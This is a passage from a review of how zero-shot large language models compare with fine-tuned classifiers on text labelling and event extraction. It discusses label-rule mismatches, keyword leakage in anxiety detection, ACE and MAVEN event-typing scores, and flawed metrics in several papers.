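Jev accepts at most 255 options per question, so Šuppa and Kopčan had to split the 352 relations into two halves and work down through the hierarchy of medical codes, which creates extra chances for error. But the number of labels may not be the main problem, since they name it as the main cause on only 4 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. On 18, they blame a rule that annotators followed but that the label's name doesn't express. In a dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate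 groups. Jev applied the label's literal meaning and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators assigned it to 150.

A language model drafted these explanations and an author checked them, so they are partly a matter of judgement. Šuppa and Kopčan also tested the idea directly by adding sentences that state the missing rules, which raised scores by an average of 2.5 points. Fully rewriting the questions with the help of labelled examples raised scores by 14.4 points, so the stated rules account for only a small part of the gain from those examples.

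OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions showed a similar pattern to Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan sorted the results into three groups: level with or above the published method, below it but at least level with a prompted language model from the same paper, and below both. (Where a paper had no such model, the middle group required at least 80% of the published score.) GPT-6 Luna Decisions fell into the same group as Jev on 41 of the 45 test sets they ran it on. They also fine-tuned other models on 500 labelled training texts, with a further set for checking. This closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev and the published method for the open language model Qwen3.8-27B, and 59% for smaller encoders.

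When there are only a few labels to choose from, large language models given no examples often match trained classifiers. In *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at classifying Nepali sentences as positive, negative or neutral, but its 1.9-point lead over NepBERTa, a Nepali BERT model fine-tuned on labelled sentences, was within the margin of error.

In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-luna, given no examples, scored 0.846 and 0.806 at detecting anxiety in social-media posts. The best fine-tuned encoder, MentalBERT, scored 0.831. When the researchers deleted keywords from the posts, MentalBERT lost 13 points and GPT-5.6-luna lost 9, leaving GPT-5.6-luna ahead by 0.720 to 0.702. MentalBERT's original lead over GPT-5.6-luna had evidently come in part from keywords that revealed the label.

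A more capable model doesn't always classify better. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to misinformation, fine-tuned models beat all the zero-shot ones. With one general set of label wordings, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.50, while the more powerful Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.42. Topic-specific wordings changed the order of some models, so the ranking depended partly on the label wording.

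### Event types

Parekh and colleagues ran the same models on ACE, with 33 event types, and MAVEN, with 168. In the table, "three steps" is their method of naming, mapping and checking events. F1 is twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of predicted and real events. The typing and finding scores have the same denominator, so dividing the typing score by the finding score gives the share of found events with the right type.

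| Model and method | ACE, finding | ACE, typing | ACE, right type (%) | MAVEN, finding | MAVEN, typing | MAVEN, right type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, one question per type | 49.1 | 36.6 | 75 | 63.0 | 13.9 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct instruction | 51.2 | 40.2 | 79 | 63.5 | 14.2 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B, three steps | 57.2 | 49.5 | 87 | 62.5 | 27.8 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, direct instruction | 52.3 | 52.3 | 100 | 61.8 | 28.9 | 47 |
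| GPT-4o, three steps | 54.9 | 54.9 | 100 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 55 |

For comparison, the supervised systems described earlier scored 74.7 on ACE and 67.2 on MAVEN for triggers with types. Those scores come from other test samples, but gaps of 20 and 35 points are too large to be due to the different samples.

On ACE, GPT-4o gave the right type to every trigger it found, so all of its errors were missed triggers or wrongly marked words. On MAVEN, it was better at finding triggers but gave about half of them the wrong type. Its best typing score is no higher than the 33.0 that ZED, a much smaller model, reached in 2022. However, ZED received a list of candidate words and was trained further on definitions like those of the event types.

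In one of Parekh and colleagues' examples, the model interpreted an event correctly but then assigned it the wrong type. The sentence describes a hurricane that "became extratropical" and later dissipated. The model first called the change a "transition", which is reasonable, but when it had to choose from MAVEN's list, it mapped "became" to the type for becoming a member of something. The final check rejected this and kept "dissipating" as a dispersal event. On ACE, the same check raised Llama 3 70B's precision in finding triggers from 32.3% to 52.8% and lowered recall by only 4 points.

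Additional reasoning brought little improvement. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, averaged 32.5 on typing over six event datasets, and GPT-4o averaged 32.0 with the same direct instruction. DEGREE, a smaller model trained on the event types in MAVEN, averaged 25.0 on the five other datasets, while Llama 3 70B averaged 31.7 with the three-step method and no training on events. A version of DEGREE trained on ACE, which has far fewer event types, averaged 11.0 on the datasets other than ACE.

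The choice of measure can make results on events look better than they are. *Extracting Events Like Code* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task among several copies of a model, which write each event as a short program and correct it when automatic checks fail. The paper reports a typing score of 54.6 on ACE for Llama 3 70B. But on a cybersecurity dataset, it reports 65.9 for triggers with types and 18.7 for finding triggers, which is impossible if a trigger must be found before it is typed. Its typing scores for direct instructions are close to those Parekh and colleagues list for naming the event types in a text without locating the triggers, so the 54.6 probably measures this easier task.

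*A Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Generative Framework with Explicit Task and Domain Conditioning* (2026) reports even lower scores for GPT-4o-mini. With all the event types listed in its instructions, the model scored 6.0 for finding triggers in the cybersecurity dataset, which has five types, and 5.6 for both finding triggers and assigning their types. On RAMS, a news dataset with 139 types, the scores were 6.3 and 2.0. The model found very few of the marked triggers in either dataset, but when it found one, it assigned the right type 94% of the time with five types and 31% with 139.

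Labelled examples make a large difference on MAVEN. Al Monsur and colleagues report a macro F1 of 62.0 for their best fine-tuned model, and 54.1 for Llama 3 8B with labelled examples in its prompt. Their figure of 24.1 without examples is doubtful, because the average precision and recall reported with it are 51.4 and 46.2, which would give 48.6 under the formula that fits their other results.

Llama 3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since, so these results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do on MAVEN. They do show which part of the task was hard for a capable general model. *LEMONADE* (2025) doesn't require a model to find triggers, only to name the type of event a report describes. The reports cover political violence and protest in many languages. GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 79.6 without examples, compared with 87.5 for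 the best supervised model, but it beat the supervised models in Burmese, Somali and Hebrew.
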